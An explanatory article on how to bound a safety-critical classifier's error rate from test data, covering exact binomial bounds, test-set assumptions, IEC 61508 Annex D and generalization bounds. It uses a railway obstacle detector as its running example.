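# Estimating a classifier's error rate for safety-critical use: controlled experiments and the management of their test data

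## What the experiment estimates and what the estimate assumes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort camera images into "obstacle on the track" and "track clear". In a learned classifier, developers fit the sorting rules to a large collection of examples instead of writing them by hand. When a classifier is part of a safety-critical system, where a malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment, its developers and the authority that approves the system need to know how often it makes mistakes. One way to find out is a controlled experiment. Testers freeze the classifier, run it on examples whose right answers they already know, count the wrong answers, and use the count to compute an upper limit on the rate of mistakes to expect in use. The calculation is short, but most of the difficulty lies in where the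 examples come from, who has used them before, and how closely they resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.

### Instances, labels and two kinds of error

Freight trains that run with no staff on board need a detector for obstacles on the track ahead. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analysed such a detector for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. Its classifiers process camera images, and the train's control system receives either "obstacle" or "no obstacle".

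An instance is an image together with its correct answer, called the label, which usually comes from a person who has looked at the image. Developers fit the classifier to one collection of instances, the training data. Testers measure its errors on another, the test data, which the developers have kept out of training. This separation matters because a classifier that had merely memorised its training images would classify all of them correctly and might still be useless on images from the next stretch of line.

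The detector can miss an obstacle (a false negative), which can end in a collision, or report one that isn't there (a false positive), which stops the train unnecessarily. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore have two separate channels examine the track, and the system assumes an obstacle as soon as either channel reports one. This reduces false negatives but increases false positives. An overall error rate can hide missed obstacles. If one image in 10,000 shows an obstacle, a program that always answers "track clear" is wrong on only 0.01 percent of images but misses every obstacle. The figure of interest for this detector is therefore how often it misses the obstacle in images that contain one.

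### The error probability depends on the context

A frozen classifier is usually deterministic: the same image produces the same answer every time. The chance in "error probability" comes from the inputs, since nobody knows which image will arrive next. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes this explicit for a neural network in an aircraft. Write f for the classifier, X for an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, and Y for its true label. The error probability is then

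P(f(X) ≠ Y) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(X = x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, and 1_f(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Every input that the classifier gets wrong contributes the frequency with which that input occurs. To obtain the false negative probability, one restricts the distribution to inputs that contain an obstacle.

The formula combines the classifier's error rate under each condition with how often that condition occurs, which depends on where the classifier is used. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of obstacles by day and 10 percent at night. On a line where 90 percent of obstacles appear in daylight, it misses 1.9 percent overall. On a line where only 20 percent appear in daylight, the same detector misses 8.2 percent.

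An error rate is incomplete without the distribution of inputs it applies to, because it can change when the distribution does. This happens regularly in hospitals. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on learned components in physical systems, describes medical imaging systems that developers train on data from a university hospital and then install in a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises. For driving, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) contrasts a Californian highway with an old Italian city and suggests a separate distribution, or even a separate model, for each.

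### Error, failure and hazard

A wrong answer on one image does not necessarily endanger anyone. In Pai's example, a neural network looks for No Entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The system collects the network's answers on twelve images and confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six. A single missed image is an error, but the system fails only if the network misses the sign in at least seven of the twelve, because the crew then gets no alert. Even then, the pilots may brake in time, since it is their job to watch for signs themselves.

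An error is a wrong answer on an instance. A failure means that the system does not perform its safety function when the situation calls for it, and a hazard is a dangerous situation that can lead to harm. Authors distinguish these terms differently. Kaindl and Kramer define failure as the complete loss of a component's ability to do its job, which fits a computer that stops working better than a network that keeps running but misses a lorry. Aviation engineers use the word more broadly. Pai counts malfunction as well as loss of function, and treats every incorrect response of the model as a model failure. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. The broader usage suits classifiers, since a crew can notice a blank display but not a missed detection.

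What counts as a hazard also depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Gleirscher and colleagues place the hazard at the detector's output, where the detector signals "no obstacle" although an obstacle is present, so failure and hazard coincide in their analysis. In any case, safety targets limit hazards, but a test on single images measures errors, so an engineer needs a model of the whole system to derive the hazard rate from the error rate.

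### Why safety engineers want a number, and why software rarely has one

The National Academies committee, adapting definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm, and considers a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Authorities and standards bodies turn that level into targets. For the obstacle detector, Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous miss in ten million hours, reasoning that a freight train in a collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train. According to Pai, US civil aviation guidance allows 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, and requires lower rates for more severe consequences. Engineers divide the target among the parts of the system, so they need an estimated rate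 for each part to compare with its share.

Hardware parts have such figures, but most software does not. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity levels from 1 to 4 and sets a numerical target for each. These targets cover random failures of the function, but Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that the standard classes software failures as systematic and sets no explicit number for them. Software takes the level of the function it serves, and its developers meet that level by following recommended methods. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd. They know of very few cases in which anyone demonstrated the software's implied reliability to an assessor, and they believe such demonstrations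 should be routine. Pai writes that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead scale the rigour of development to the severity of a failure. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, rests on the same principle.

Relying on evidence of careful development makes some sense for conventional software. The program has a written specification, a fault is a departure from it, and once a reviewer finds the fault, a programmer can remove it for good. The National Academies committee observes that a learned classifier's specification consists of its training examples, which can never cover every possible input, and finds that learned components have significant error rates by their nature. If errors remain after the most careful development, evidence of careful development cannot replace an estimate of how many remain. Pai expects aviation regulators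 to demand numerical targets for learned components in addition to a rigorous development process.

The National Academies report, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, compares an accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The gap is seven orders of magnitude, although the comparison is loose because benchmark accuracy is per image and system targets are usually per hour of operation. The committee does not expect better learning methods alone to close this gap. Extra sensors and fault detection have to make up the rest, and designers still need the classifier's own error rate to work out how much that is.

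### Kaindl and Kramer's loop

Kaindl and Kramer describe an iterative procedure for bounding a learned classifier's probability of error and using that bound in the system's hazard analysis. Developers seldom do this for ordinary software.

1. Developers prepare data and train the classifier as usual.
2. They estimate the probability of errors through controlled experiments and determine a bound on the true error.
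3. If the bound is too high, they return to the first step with additional data; otherwise they stop.

The additional data should above all include edge cases and near misses. The idea is attractive because it specifies when in development the experiment takes place and what follows from its result. It is also more ambitious than ISO 26262, which contains no explicit estimate of failure probabilities for software.

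The second step combines the count of errors in an experiment with a generalization bound, a limit calculated from performance on the training data plus an allowance for the complexity of the model. Kaindl and Kramer concede that for deep networks such limits are still orders of magnitude away from the measured error. In the third step, extra edge cases change the mix of inputs, so training and test data may no longer follow the same distribution, and Kaindl and Kramer describe the procedure as a heuristic use of statistics. A developer who repeats the loop with the same test instances until the bound is acceptable will also end up with a bound that is too favourable.

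Their demand that instances fit the context is more durable. They argue that anyone who hand-picks instances for learning must make sure that these instances come into play in the right circumstances once the system is in use. They state this demand for training, but it applies at least as strongly to testing, since successes or errors on test instances from the wrong context are weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in its planned use. From chemical risk assessment they borrow the concept of an applicability domain, which is the range of inputs within which a model may interpolate and beyond which it must not extrapolate. Inside the domain, the false positive and false negative rates have to stay below set thresholds. For inputs outside it, a classifier that can decline to answer would be useful. They also conjecture that engineers could treat context as they treat temperature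 for hardware, whose probability of failure differs between cold and hot environments.

Kaindl and Kramer propose this approach in what they call a vision paper, which reports no experiment and no bound for an actual classifier. They say that managing data for such experiments will be new, but they give no procedure for it.

### Why verification comes down to testing

The National Academies committee concludes that verification "is forced to rely on testing" because formal proofs are too limited. In conventional engineering, a verifier can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for a vision system. The committee's example is the difficulty of formally stating that there is a car in an image. Proofs exist for narrow properties, such as stability when the pixels change by less than a fixed amount, but the methods do not scale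 to large networks. Testing includes checking whether the data cover the intended conditions of use, estimating error rates, and looking for faults in what the classifier has learned, such as telling bears from dogs by the snow in the background.

The committee is wary of a single average error rate. Learning methods tend to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so a classifier with a low overall error rate can still have a high one in situations where an error could kill someone. The committee therefore wants verifiers to measure errors separately in each operational scenario, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, with stricter limits where the harm would be worse. The definition of error probability allows this, because each scenario has its own distribution of inputs and hence its own P(f(X) ≠ Y), though each also needs its own test instances.

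### The inference and its five premises

Developers fix a classifier f. Testers specify the distribution of inputs that the application context produces, draw n instances from it, run f on them and count k errors. From k, n and a small number δ, say 0.05, they compute an upper confidence bound on the true error probability. The method they use gives a bound below the true error probability in at most a fraction δ of such experiments. They then assert that the error probability in deployment does not exceed the bound, and give the bound to the engineers who calculate the hazard rate.

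The count alone does not justify that assertion. Ladkin lists the conditions for inferring the reliability of conventional software from its operating record: the inputs must have the same distribution in future use as in the record, the time to the next failure must not depend on the program's history, observers must have caught every failure, and no unnoticed factor may have influenced the results. For a classifier and a set of labelled instances, there are five corresponding requirements. If any of them is breached, the same k and n still give the same limit, but the stated confidence no longer applies to the system in use.

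1. The instances represent deployment. An annex to IEC 61508 on statistical evaluation contains the condition that test data follow the distribution of demands in operation, as Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list post, quotes it. Small departures can be fatal. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in which the critical function routinely fails. An operating record without that combination looks excellent and is no guide to a site where the combination now and then occurs.

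2. The instances are independent of one another. Successive frames from one camera show almost the same scene, so a thousand frames of one fallen tree carry far less information than a thousand separate obstacles. Pai admits that the images in his aircraft example violate the assumption. He keeps it for deriving the requirements and rules it out for verifying them.

3. The labels are right. Testers count an error when the classifier's answer differs from the label, so an annotator who overlooks the same grey shape in the fog as the classifier turns a miss into a success. Ladkin and Littlewood demand perfect failure detection for conventional software, without false alarms.

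4. The developers fixed the classifier without help from these instances. Training on them is the obvious breach. Choosing between two versions by their test results is a less obvious one. The National Academies committee wants a separate team to specify and collect the data for verification.

5. Deployment stays as it was when the testers described it. If the mix of inputs drifts, Pai notes, the probability of a miss may drift with it, and so an estimate holds only for as long as the distribution is stable. The relevant conditions can include some that nobody thought to record. Ladkin tells of software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all; the assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

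## From counted errors to an upper bound

Suppose testers run the obstacle detector on 3,000 independent images that contain an obstacle, and it misses none of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. A detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 would pass this test without a miss about three times in four, and one that misses one in 2,000 would do so more than one time in five. For a detector that misses one in 100, a clean result is practically impossible. The upper confidence bound is the rate, somewhere between these last two, above which a clean result would be too unlikely to attribute to luck.

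### The exact bound

Let p be the true error probability, which nobody knows, and let n be the number of instances, which the testers fix in advance. If the instances are independent draws from one distribution, each is like a toss of the same biased coin, and the number of errors X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = j) = C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j instances out of n. Adding these terms from j = 0 to j = k gives F(k; n, p), the probability of k errors or fewer. It falls as p rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to make so few errors. Testers who have counted k errors can therefore raise p until F has dropped to δ, and stop there:

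U = the largest p for which F(k; n, p) ≥ δ.

U is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, named after the two statisticians who published the method in 1934. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, use it to bound the chance that a moving system leaves its predicted region, and call the calculation binomial tail inversion. In practice, a program computes U as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automated graders, points out that the beta distribution is used here only to compute the bound, not as a Bayesian prior.

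The proof of the guarantee treats the true p as fixed. The bound is below p only if the testers count so few errors, k, that F(k; n, p) is less than δ. If m is the largest such count, the bound is too low exactly when X ≤ m, and the probability of that is F(m; n, p), which is less than δ. If there is no such count, the bound is never too low. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or require n to be large.

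Errors come in whole numbers, so the bound is usually higher than it has to be. For a classifier with a true error probability of 0.1 percent, tested on 4,000 instances with δ = 0.05, the bound is too low only if the classifier makes no errors. This happens in 1.8 percent of such tests, less than the permitted 5 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, describes the method as exact but often conservative. In a safety case, it is better for the bound to be too high than too low, though this requires some extra test instances. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) proves that the bound is also never below the observed error rate k/n as long as δ is at most one half.

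### How many instances a bound takes

With no errors, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to δ gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 0.05 this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 3,000 clean images therefore give a bound of just under 0.1 percent. At 99 percent confidence the numerator becomes 4.6. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent for the same bound thus takes only about 50 percent more instances, whereas a bound ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

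The table gives the smallest number of independent instances that yields each bound at 95 percent confidence.

| Errors counted | Bound of 1% | Bound of 0.1% | Bound of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 105,128 |

Allowing one error instead of none increases the required test size by more than half. The bound is closer to the observed rate when there are more errors. One error in 4,742 instances gives an observed rate of 0.02 percent, a fifth of the bound, while five in 10,511 give 0.05 percent, about half the bound. The top row, which allows no errors, requires the fewest instances for a given bound, but an acceptable classifier may fail that test. All nine figures apply only if every instance counts equally, and a weighted sample needs a different calculation.

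### The normal approximation and Hoeffding's inequality

Many engineers first learned a different formula, which treats the observed error rate as normally distributed around the true one, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). It replaces the unknown p with k/n and adds 1.645 standard deviations to get a one-sided 95 percent bound. This works well when errors are common, but when they are rare the bound is too low, which makes the classifier look safer than the test justifies. If the test finds no errors, the estimated standard deviation and the bound are both zero, however small the test. With one error in 3,000 images, the formula gives 0.09 percent, while the exact bound is 0.16 percent.

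If the true error probability is 0.1 percent and the test has 3,000 instances, the upper bound from the normal approximation is too low whenever the classifier makes no error or one error. That happens in 20 percent of tests, four times the nominal rate. According to 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, the approximation is acceptable only if the number of instances times the error probability is at least 10, which means at least 10,000 instances for an error probability of 0.1 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns in its full title against the approximation for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". That threshold is far too low for safety work, where a few thousand instances may produce only two or three errors.

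Hoeffding's inequality has the opposite weakness: it is always valid but gives away far too much. The chance that the true error probability exceeds the observed rate by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For 3,000 clean images this comes to 2.2 percent, more than twenty times the exact bound. Because the required number of images grows with the square of 1/p, lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 1.5 million clean images, compared with 2,995 for the exact bound. The inequality holds for the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, including ones that vary as much as a fair coin, so it does not take into account that rare errors vary much less.

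*COIN* (2025), a method by which a language model withholds doubtful answers, derives both bounds. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) compares the exact interval with Hoeffding's and with Bernstein's, which does take the variance into account, and finds the exact one much tighter when the probability is close to 0 or 1. In one comparison, the exact method gave a smaller margin with 100 samples than Bernstein's did with 250. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for scores on a continuous scale, to which the binomial formula does not apply, but there is no reason to prefer it for counted errors.

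### What 95 percent confidence means

A confidence level of 95 percent describes the method used to compute the bound. If many teams each drew their own test set and computed their own bound, at most one in twenty would get a bound below the true error probability. Ladkin and Littlewood instead explain the level as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question. That reading is natural, but the calculation doesn't support it, because any particular team's bound either lies above the true value or doesn't.

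The difference matters in practice. Imagine 1,000 classifiers, each with a true error probability of 0.11 percent, and an authority that accepts any classifier with no errors on 2,995 instances. About 37 of them will pass, and for each of these the authority will hold a bound of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence that is wrong. The method still works as specified, since it gives a wrong bound in fewer than 5 percent of the tests. But the probability that an accepted classifier from this batch meets the limit is zero. Anyone who wants the probability that a particular classifier is good enough has to state, before the test, how good classifiers of this sort tend to be. Bayesian bounds start from such a statement.

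Dietrich and colleagues distinguish two layers of probability. The error probability p is the chance that the classifier gets the next instance wrong. The confidence level accounts for chance in which instances the testers collected. An upper bound of 1 percent at 99.9 percent confidence is therefore very safe, but a classifier with a 1 percent error rate is still fairly poor.

### Separate bounds for misses and false alarms

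Suppose a test set has 30,000 images, 300 of them with an obstacle, and the detector gets every image right. The bound on its overall error probability is 0.01 percent. The bound on its false negative probability is 0.99 percent, about a hundred times higher, because the detector could miss an obstacle only in the 300 images that had one. The bound on its false positive probability, calculated from the other 29,700 images, is again about 0.01 percent.

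Each kind of error thus needs its own count, denominator and bound, and each bound has its own chance of being too low. With two bounds at 95 percent, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 10 percent. The usual remedy is to divide δ among the bounds. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) does this for a classifier whose inputs fall into K groups. Each group gets an exact interval with δ/K, and by the union bound (the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances) all K intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A developer who worries mainly about missed obstacles can instead give false negatives the larger share of δ, which lowers the number of images with obstacles that the test requires.

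Dividing δ among several bounds only slowly increases the number of instances each one needs, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. With no errors, a single bound of 0.1 percent needs 2,995 instances. If there are two such bounds, each needs 3,688, and if there are ten, each needs 5,296. The total grows much faster because every bound needs its own instances. If an authority follows the National Academies committee and asks for a separate miss rate in each of ten driving scenarios, the developer has to find nearly 53,000 instances, and those for the rare scenarios will be the hardest to find.

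Testers can leave δ undivided in one case, when the authority accepts a classifier only if every bound lies below its limit. The authority can then wrongly accept a classifier that breaches a limit only if the bound for that limit comes out too low, which happens in at most 5 percent of experiments, whatever the other bounds are. Engineers who later use several bounds together in a hazard calculation have to divide δ, because they need all of those bounds to hold at once.

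### Where testing runs out

A test of thirty thousand labelled images is large but manageable, and it supports a bound of 10⁻⁴. Safety requirements can be many orders of magnitude stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from the requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. They do not consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

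They then calculate that, for an observer with no earlier beliefs about the software, the probability of a further t hours without a failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Their calculation is Bayesian, but they note that the classical approach generally agrees to within a factor of ten. The 3/n rule is somewhat more demanding, requiring 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours to bound the rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour.

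In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for a program that processes a stream of inputs. If each input causes a failure with probability p and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

At ten inputs per second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight requires p to be below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Under the 3/n rule, a classifier for which any single error counted as a failure would have to classify about 10¹⁵ labelled images without a mistake, and labelling them at one image per second would take an annotator more than 30 million years.

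Running many copies in parallel shortens the test in proportion to their number, but Butler and Finelli calculate that even 10,000 copies of their flight program would run for 114 years before the first expected failure. Running faster than real time helps more, at least for systems that seldom receive an input. If the program gets one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.32 years. An image classifier can also process stored images much faster than a train encounters them, but the tester still has to establish whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli observe that this often takes longer than running the program. For images, the time needed to collect and label them limits how fast testing can go.

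Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. After the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the mean time to the next failure that the developers could claim, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the same trend for six experimental programs and estimated that just finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A developer who retrains a classifier on its errors should probably expect something similar, because most of the early errors will come from common situations.

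The same calculation applies to road vehicles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study of driving tests, along with Butler and Finelli, to support the point that a statistically significant result requires a very large number of hours of testing.

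Testing can still establish bounds of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per instance for a classifier, which are useful if the surrounding system can tolerate single errors, as Pai's sign detector does by voting over twelve images. Support for a figure like 10⁻⁹ has to come from the structure of the system or from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of the other evidence too. In their example, an observer who wants to claim a median of 10⁶ hours to failure after only 10³ hours of testing must essentially have believed it before the test.

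### Annex D of IEC 61508-7

IEC 61508 contains a version of the same calculation. Annex D of Part 7, which sets no requirements, covers software that has already been in use. Its user counts failure-free demands on the software, or failure-free hours of operation, instead of test instances. At 95 percent confidence, the 2010 edition, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, calls for 300 failure-free demands for a safety function that acts on demand at safety integrity level 1, and 300,000 at level 4. A function that runs continuously needs from 3 million to 3 billion failure-free hours. The 3 in these figures comes from the bound 3/n.

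Ladkin and Littlewood print tables similar to the annex's, but with numbers ten times smaller. Each integrity level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the annex calculates for the strict end of the range while they calculate for the lenient end. This choice can determine whether a client has enough evidence. They describe a client who has about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at level 3. That is more than the 3 × 10⁷ hours he needs by their table, but less than the 3 × 10⁸ he needs by the annex's.

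They would turn him down anyway, because they doubt that the calculation applies. An operating system retains information while it runs, so a single "input" is everything that happens between switching it on and switching it off, and such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice. The annex describes its method as particularly appropriate for operating systems. In a mailing-list post, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Ladkin (2015) takes this as a clear sign that the annex needs revising.

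Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software. They give the example of a program with a counter that overflows, which works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program cannot handle 29 February, so it could run for 35,040 hours from March 2016 and fail the day after. The counter objection does not apply to a frozen classifier whose answer depends only on the current image, so in this respect such a classifier fits the binomial model better than most conventional software does. The leap-year objection still applies, because a test that ran from spring to autumn would not show how the classifier performs in snow.

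The strictest condition for a developer relying on field experience is that the software must not change. In Kaindl and Kramer's example, a program built for level 1 qualifies for level 2 after enough successful use, but only "without any single change". Daniels and Tudor add that it must run on the same hardware. They also write that a single failure means starting again, which is true of the annex's table. The exact bound, however, can allow for failures as long as nobody repairs the program in between.

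A third edition is in development, with voting to close on 13 November 2026, and its catalogue entry lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D (IEC, 2026). According to IEC, the new edition of the standard's first part will also clarify how its scope relates to artificial intelligence. Neither entry lists any relaxation of the rule about unchanged software, which is severe for a learned classifier because new weights make a new program. A developer who retrains the obstacle detector on the misses of its first winter may well improve it, but the improved detector starts with no hours of operation. Even the old detector's record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody labels the images from a train in service, and a miss that does not end in a collision can easily be mistaken for a success.

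## Bounds from training data and from earlier evidence

A developer who has 10,000 labelled images of obstacles and sets aside 3,000 for testing can train the detector on only 7,000, and will probably get a worse detector. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, considers this loss very severe, because for some learning problems the withheld instances would have reduced the error probability from one half to zero. The developer may therefore want to train on all the images and bound the error rate using either the errors on the training images or what engineers already know about detectors of this kind.

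### Generalization bounds

The generalization bounds in Kaindl and Kramer's procedure need only the training data. They have the form

true error ≤ training error + f(H, D, δ),

where H is the set of classifiers that training could have produced and D is the training data. The left-hand side is what a safety case needs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that if each input counts according to how often it occurs in operation, this error is the same as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

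The extra term f accounts for the fact that training selects a classifier for doing well on these same instances. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 classifiers on ten images, and each classifier guesses at random between two classes. There is a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that classifier still has only a 50 percent chance of getting an eleventh image right.

Langford's simplest correction for this selection is the Occam's razor bound. Before looking at the data, the developer gives every possible classifier a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Each classifier then gets the exact bound for test sets, but with δ multiplied by its weight. By the union bound, all these bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the one for whichever classifier comes out of training holds too. A common choice is to give a classifier that takes L bits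 to describe the weight 2^(−L). If it makes no errors on n training instances, its bound is roughly

(ln(1/δ) + L · ln 2) / n.

With L = 0 this is the 3/n rule. For a bound of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, a tiny classifier of 1,000 bits needs about 696,000 training instances without an error, compared with 2,995 error-free test instances. Langford proves that nobody can improve the bound much in general without more information about the learning problem. It can still be useful for small classifiers and small data sets. On some of the smaller data sets he tried, it was tighter than a test-set bound that used a fifth of the data.

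The formula gives no useful bound for a neural network. Thirteen million weights of 32 bits each make 416 million bits, and with 50,000 training images the formula gives a bound of about 5,800 on a probability that cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is called vacuous because it excludes nothing. Kaindl and Kramer note that bounds based on two older measures of complexity, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, also fail for deep networks because these networks have such a large capacity. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity reflects how well those classifiers can fit randomly assigned labels. If a network can fit random labels on its training images, then fitting the real ones is not evidence that it has learned anything general.

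### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid paying for every bit of every weight. The developer chooses a probability distribution P over the network's weights before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution, Q. The classifier draws fresh weights from Q for each input. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

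where both errors are averages over Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved away from P, and kl is the same measure for two biased coins. If a network still works when its weights change slightly, Q can be broad, the divergence stays small, and so does the bound.

For safety work, however, the divergence has to be very small. If the training error is zero, the left-hand side is almost exactly the true error. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.2, so a bound of 0.1 percent requires a divergence of at most about 51. A bound of 0.01 percent is impossible even if training has not changed the weights. If the classifier made no errors on a test set of 60,000 images, the bound would be 0.005 percent.

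Many networks keep most of their accuracy after heavy compression. Compression bounds use this by replacing the long description of the original network with the short description of the compressed one. Strictly, this bound applies only to the compressed network, so that is the one to install.

Published PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks have improved a great deal. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports a bound of 1.5 percent for a small network that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and has a test error of 1 percent. For a network of about 13 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the bound is 18 percent and the test error is 14.6 percent. These bounds are respectable, but the ordinary test gives tighter ones. With the 10,000 test images in each data set, the exact method gives bounds of about 1.2 percent for MNIST and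 15.2 percent for CIFAR-10 at 95 percent confidence.

The CIFAR-10 result also relies heavily on what amounts to a test set. Its developers used part of the data to choose P and the rest to compute the bound. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, observe that Q then hardly differed from P, which makes the procedure equivalent to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, but with more complicated mathematics. They leave priors chosen this way out of their own work and still judge the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks "significantly weaker" than estimates from a split. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) ranks PAC-Bayes bounds among the tightest known for randomised classifiers but describes them as often loose in practice.

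The case for using training data is strongest when the data set is very small, because every instance withheld for testing is a significant loss to training. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, examined this case with 30 to 60 instances. They generated artificial classification problems with a single input variable and optimised both the learning method and the bound for them, which nobody could do for a real detector. PAC-Bayes gave a slightly lower bound than a common approximation to the test-set bound, but the exact binomial bound, with 40 percent of the data for training and 60 percent for testing, was the lowest. However, the classifier with the lowest bound had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifier, so an authority that looked only at bounds would have approved the worse classifier.

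A PAC-Bayes bound covers a classifier that keeps drawing new weights, so it does not directly apply to a frozen detector, which uses one set. Langford concedes that his version for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, is "not precisely a bound" on the trained classifier's error, but he adds that the randomized classifier can be made to agree with the trained one almost always.

The second difficulty, which is more serious in practice, is that safety-critical training data rarely follow the distribution in deployment, because developers add rare obstacles and near misses, as Kaindl and Kramer recommend. If half of the training images show the line at night, the bound applies to a railway where half of the obstacles appear at night. A developer with a separate test set can train on any mixture, since only the test set has to match the distribution in deployment.

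### Ranking models and certifying one

Generalization bounds can still help a developer choose between candidates. Kaindl and Kramer draw on a large 2020 experimental comparison in which Jiang and colleagues checked how well various complexity measures track the performance of trained networks on new data. Many measures based on the size of the weights, or on the margin by which a network gets its training instances right, did poorly. Measures of sharpness, which is how quickly the error rises when the weights are perturbed, did best. Kaindl and Kramer conclude that developers could already use a sharpness-based bound for model selection, perhaps together with other measures. They say the same of a compression bound that is orders of magnitude too high but ranks networks almost correctly.

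Bounds can rank the candidates perfectly and still be unusable, for example if every one is a thousand times too high. A strong correlation across one collection of networks does not guarantee anything about the next network. It is sensible to use such measures to help pick a candidate and then test that candidate on fresh instances, which also keeps the test data out of the choice.

### Assuming a distribution for the scores

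Many classifiers compute a score and answer "obstacle" if the score exceeds a threshold. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, use the scores to get more information from each test image. If the threshold is zero and the scores for images that contain an obstacle are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a miss is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Every such test image helps to estimate μ and σ, including those the classifier gets right.

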